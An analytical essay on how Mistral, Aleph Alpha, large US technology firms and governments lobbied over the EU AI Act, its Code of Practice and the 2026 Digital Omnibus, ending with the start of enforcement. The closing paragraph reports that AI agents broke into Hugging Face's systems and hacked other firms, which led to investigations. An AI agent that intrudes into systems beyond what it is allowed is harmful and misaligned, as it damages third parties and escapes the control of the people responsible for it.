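Mistral had access to very senior officials from the start. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, just over two months after the company was founded. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had been able "to say something one week" and hear the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner influenced France's position on the Act, although the words it quotes do not mention the Act and Polu did not work for Mistral.

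The French government also had its own reasons to protect Mistral. France's public investment bank had put undisclosed sums into the company's first two funding rounds, according to the news site Electron Libre. Barrot told the Senate that Europe had fallen behind the American technology giants and needed a lead in AI to escape their dominance. Given these aims, the government might well have opposed strict rules on models without prompting from O.

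In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at the government's August retreat in Meseberg. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company asked the government to regulate only applications of AI, not the models. The government took up this argument, but Google and Microsoft had been making it since 2022, so it is hard to say whose lobbying worked.

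French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October to discuss cooperation on AI. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". At a trilogue meeting in November, the three governments reportedly opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

Later that month the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. The EU would impose no penalties at first, but could introduce them later if developers broke the codes.

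Parliament could not ignore this. The Council approves such laws by a qualified majority, which requires governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of that population and could have blocked the Act with any fourth country.

### Three versions of the rules

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It differs from both Parliament's text and the three governments' proposal:

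| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct | Binding |
| Information about the model | Documentation for firms building on it, and an entry in an EU database | Model cards | Documentation for authorities and for firms building on it, with an exception for most open models |
| Testing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Left to the codes | Only models with systemic risk |
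| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Under the deal, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

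O still thought in 2026 that the threshold made "no sense", because it applies whether a model studies clouds for a weather service or makes products for children. He told the inquiry that developers of models above it had to seek authorisation, but the Act requires only notification. He also worried about small companies, although few could afford to train such a model. His better point was that training one will become easier, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover more developers.

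Campaigners thought the deal was far too weak. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), together with LobbyControl and the Observatoire des multinationales, warned just before Parliament's final vote in March that general-purpose AI "was largely exempted from the rules". In its longer article, Corporate Europe Observatory claims that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies "successfully captured the policy-making process".

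The deal contains large concessions. Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to look for risks and reduce them, but the final law requires this only for models with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above the threshold at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4. The Future Society, a research organisation, had estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier discussed in October. Parliament had also expressly included open models, which anyone may download and modify. The deal exempts them from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Mistral had released its first model as an open model.

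Both start-ups were satisfied. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

But the governments that had backed them lost on the main question, whether the law should bind model developers at all. Even providers below the threshold must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material, or face fines. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all tried to remove such a requirement. The companies also failed to get text chatbots exempted from the rule that people must be told they are talking to a machine. "Largely exempted" fairly describes how the law treats the risks of smaller models, but not the law as a whole.

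The start-ups were also probably not responsible for all of the concessions. The negotiators were already discussing tiers in October, before the three governments' revolt, and both Google and Microsoft had asked for rules limited to the most capable models. The revolt probably helped make the strictest tier smaller and the duties below it lighter. Mistral contributed to that through its access in Paris, but "captured" implies more control than the final text shows.

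Mensch's later testimony also supports a more modest reading. He told the inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral had five people working on compliance with all the regulations it faced, including the AI Act, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He called this tiresome but workable for a company with 1,000 employees, as Mistral then had, and said it would frighten off someone starting a new company.

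### Microsoft's investment

In February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and offer the start-up's models on its servers. The news embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to the American companies. Green MEPs asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

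The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said that the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) concluded from this, in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The overlap is likely, since negotiators reached the December deal on the Act less than three months before the Microsoft partnership was announced.

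An overlap does not show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. O had been campaigning against the rules on models since the summer, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose them. The two companies' positions also differed. In October Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, which would have applied to its partner OpenAI, while O rejected any rules on models themselves. Still, the talks gave Mistral a financial interest that governments defending it as a European champion would have wanted to know about.

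Mensch presented Mistral to the inquiry as a counterweight to the American firms. He said he and his co-founders had started it to oppose an emerging oligopoly, that venture-capital firms held less than 30 per cent of it, and that it refused takeover offers. He also complained that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and "are the ones who win". His description of their resources is fair, but the French government took up Mistral's cause in the autumn of 2023.

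## The Code of Practice and the revision of the Act, 2024 to 2026

The December 2023 deal set out the duties of general-purpose model developers only in broad terms. The Act requires every developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but it doesn't specify what the policy must contain or which tests to run. Article 56 left such details to a Code of Practice. One reason was that developers can meet the same duty by different technical means, as Marcelin and Apraxine explained in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), a briefing for MEPs.

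The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Signing and following it is a straightforward way to show compliance, while a company that refuses must do more work to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. The Code's details also determine how much the duties cost, so the companies had as much reason to lobby over the Code as over the Act.

### Who took part in the drafting

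Thirteen independent experts chosen by the Commission began writing the Code in September 2024, in four working groups. More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The fullest account of what followed is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl in April 2025 from confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants.

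Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported guest list, and Mistral also took part. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Participants said the organisers promised to send them the minutes but never did.

In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand on an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some participants said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society and copyright holders far outnumbered the developers, which should have given them an advantage in the voting, but unlike the developers, they could not challenge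 an answer or discuss a draft at length with the chairs.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission at a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". They were outnumbered, but this mattered less because they also had their own workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. The drafters also needed to know which safety tests were feasible, and developers were well placed to tell them. That was a good reason to hold the workshops, but not to withhold the minutes. Civil society groups had their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

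The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said nobody received "structural favouring" and everyone took part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the workshops held only for providers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other observers praised how many groups could take part but found the pace and technical detail a barrier.

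Another complaint came two months later, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had seen the latest text when other participants had not. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, so both were well placed to hear of this, but their article gives no source for the claim.

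### Discrimination and copyright in the drafts

Two provisions on which Google and Microsoft lobbied changed considerably between drafts:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce | On a list of risks for "potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that developers must always assess, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights |
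| Datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

The second draft had one list of risks that developers had to address, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and another that was optional. Google and Microsoft both asked governments to move large-scale, illegal discrimination to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their papers, found the same wording in both, and concluded that the two rivals had coordinated. They may instead have copied a trade association's text, though that would differ little from coordinating.

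The experts made the change in the third draft, which required developers to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The second condition comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, so companies can argue that discrimination falls outside it because a small, cheap model can discriminate just as an advanced one can. But if thousands of employers use the same model to sift applications, its biases affect applicants to all of them. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former MEPs told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, of their "great concern" about the loophole.

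The final text partly met this concern. Every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers must address. The developer still judges first whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

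On copyright, the companies did better in the final text than in the third draft. Developers often train models on datasets that someone else collected, and the second draft would have made them check whether the material was lawful to use. Google and Microsoft objected that this would "reverse the burden of proof". Authors replied that they could not prove anything without knowing which works a company had used. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts", and those words appeared in the third draft. Lawyers use the phrase so often that this may be a coincidence, but the change went in the direction industry wanted.

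None of the final Code's five copyright measures covers datasets from third parties. The Act still requires developers to have a copyright policy, and authors can still sue, but signatories no longer promise to make any particular check on a dataset they acquire. The final text is firmer than the third draft on model output. It requires signatories to install proportionate safeguards against output that infringes copyright, while the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk.

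When signatories collect material from the web themselves, they must obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. Robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists what automated programs should not copy. Copyright holders consider it too crude because its designers did not have AI training in mind, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

Industry's broader complaint, that the experts were adding duties lawmakers had rejected, had some basis. One objection in the unsigned paper was to compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, and the Act requires developers to test the most capable models but does not say that outsiders must do it. In another respect, the Code may be less strict than the Act. An MEP complained that it seems to exempt developers in some circumstances from the Act's requirement to keep information on energy use. The Commission answered that it could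 only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, opened an inquiry.

### The Commission's contractors

The two campaign groups made a separate complaint to the Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the drafting. These were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). All had links to companies that the Code would cover:

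- **Wavestone** helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
- **Intellera** belongs to Accenture, which bought it in April 2024 and calls itself a key partner of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.
- **CEPS** had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

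Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission's tender had excluded firms with conflicting interests that could harm their work. The groups argued that the Commission should therefore have rejected the bid. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem even if legal. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties.

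Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not reply. Participants said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising was a sensitive task, because 13 experts could hardly read every submission closely and would have relied on the summaries. But the groups produced no example of a summary that favoured a company, and nobody has accused the consultants of writing the rules.

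According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not answered their questions. They complained to the Ombudsman in June 2025, but it is unclear how the complaint ended. The inquiry into energy reporting is a separate case.

### Pressure from Meta and the US government

Meta campaigned more openly than the other companies. In September 2024 it coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", soon after the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had criticised EU digital rules in a report on competitiveness. According to LobbyControl, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

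Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code without significant changes. At the Munich Security Conference that month, he said the company would ask Donald Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned at a summit in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI, and Virkkunen promised at the same summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

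In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, which confirmed receiving the letter. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act. The third draft had come out the month before, so the letter cannot explain that draft's changes on discrimination and copyright, though it may have affected the final text. The remarks by Kaplan, Vance and Trump are more likely to have influenced the third draft.

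The companies could also refuse to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society participant told the campaign groups, adding that the Commission would want to concede just enough to win their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could instead give the Code general validity by a formal decision, which would make it the official way to judge compliance whether or not companies signed. National governments could have blocked such a decision by a qualified majority, and the Commission, which had promised simpler rules, had little desire to make one.

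### Who signed

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. A day later, Google and Meta were undecided and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Five of the six companies eventually signed, as Soares (2026) records in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

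Anthropic gave the warmest public endorsement, saying that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It already had a published policy on managing dangerous capabilities, so it had to change less than some competitors to comply. OpenAI presented its signature as a commitment to offering Europeans capable and secure models, and urged Europe to put more effort into building AI.

Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, particularly through departures from copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Before Microsoft signed, Brad Smith said the company wanted to be supportive. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, which campaigners had objected to.

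Mistral's position was mixed. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier in 2025 that fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI held Europe back more than regulation did. But a week before the Code came out, he joined dozens of European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral then signed the Code. Signing was largely consistent with its request for a pause, because the duties would apply in August anyway and the Code was the easiest way to meet them.

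Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati had already argued that Meta's stance was unrelated to the Code's content, because the company had announced it in February, before the text was final. But Kaplan's position in February was conditional, and Google and Microsoft shared his complaint about the Code's scope. Both signed anyway, so Meta's objection was probably not only legal.

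### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Commission argued that simpler rules and less paperwork would make compliance easier and European technology companies more competitive. There was also a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, as many of the technical standards and guidelines on how to comply did not exist yet.

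Parliament and the Council separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package to adopt them before that date. They entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main changes are these:

- **High-risk systems.** The rules for uses such as hiring and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.
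- **Marking of AI content.** Systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to what they generate.
- **Staff training.** Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- **New bans.** The Act now prohibits using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

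The law firm lists no change to the duties of general-purpose model developers. The amendments mainly affect how they are supervised. When a company builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office alone now oversees both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The company no longer has to deal with authorities in many countries, but the AI Office has more power over it.

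Civil society organisations called the Omnibus "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were judging the whole package, including the changes to data protection law, for which Aura Salla is rapporteur and which were still under negotiation in July 2026. The description is too strong for the AI changes alone, given the new bans. But the delay means that job applicants and students will wait another 16 months for protection from badly designed systems.

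LobbyControl also criticises how the Commission prepared the package. Of 138 participants in five "reality check" workshops, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Companies are well placed to say what compliance costs, but they have little reason to mention what people would lose if the EU relaxed the law.

The campaign groups found that the package closely matched the demands of two trade associations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Dot Europe. But in a paper for the Irish presidency of the Council, Meta wrote that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul" of EU digital rules and a pause in carrying out new ones. Mistral had sought a delay through the executives' letter and got one for high-risk systems but not for models. Less is known about what Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in their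 own names.

In 2022, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had argued that the Act's duties should fall on risky uses rather than on the models. Under the amended Act, the duties on models were in force by August 2026, but most of those on risky uses were not.

### The start of enforcement

The duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to correct problems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

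Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use these powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office has 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares, but only 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget.

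American pressure also continued. LobbyControl reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid retaliation. That case concerned the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest online platforms. By the end of July the Commission had announced an €890 million fine on Google under that law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

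The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler found supervision "very cooperative" until August. The office now expected companies to have signed the Code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way, and it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Virkkunen would not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

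In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had signed the Code, which includes commitments on cyberattacks and loss of control, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents.
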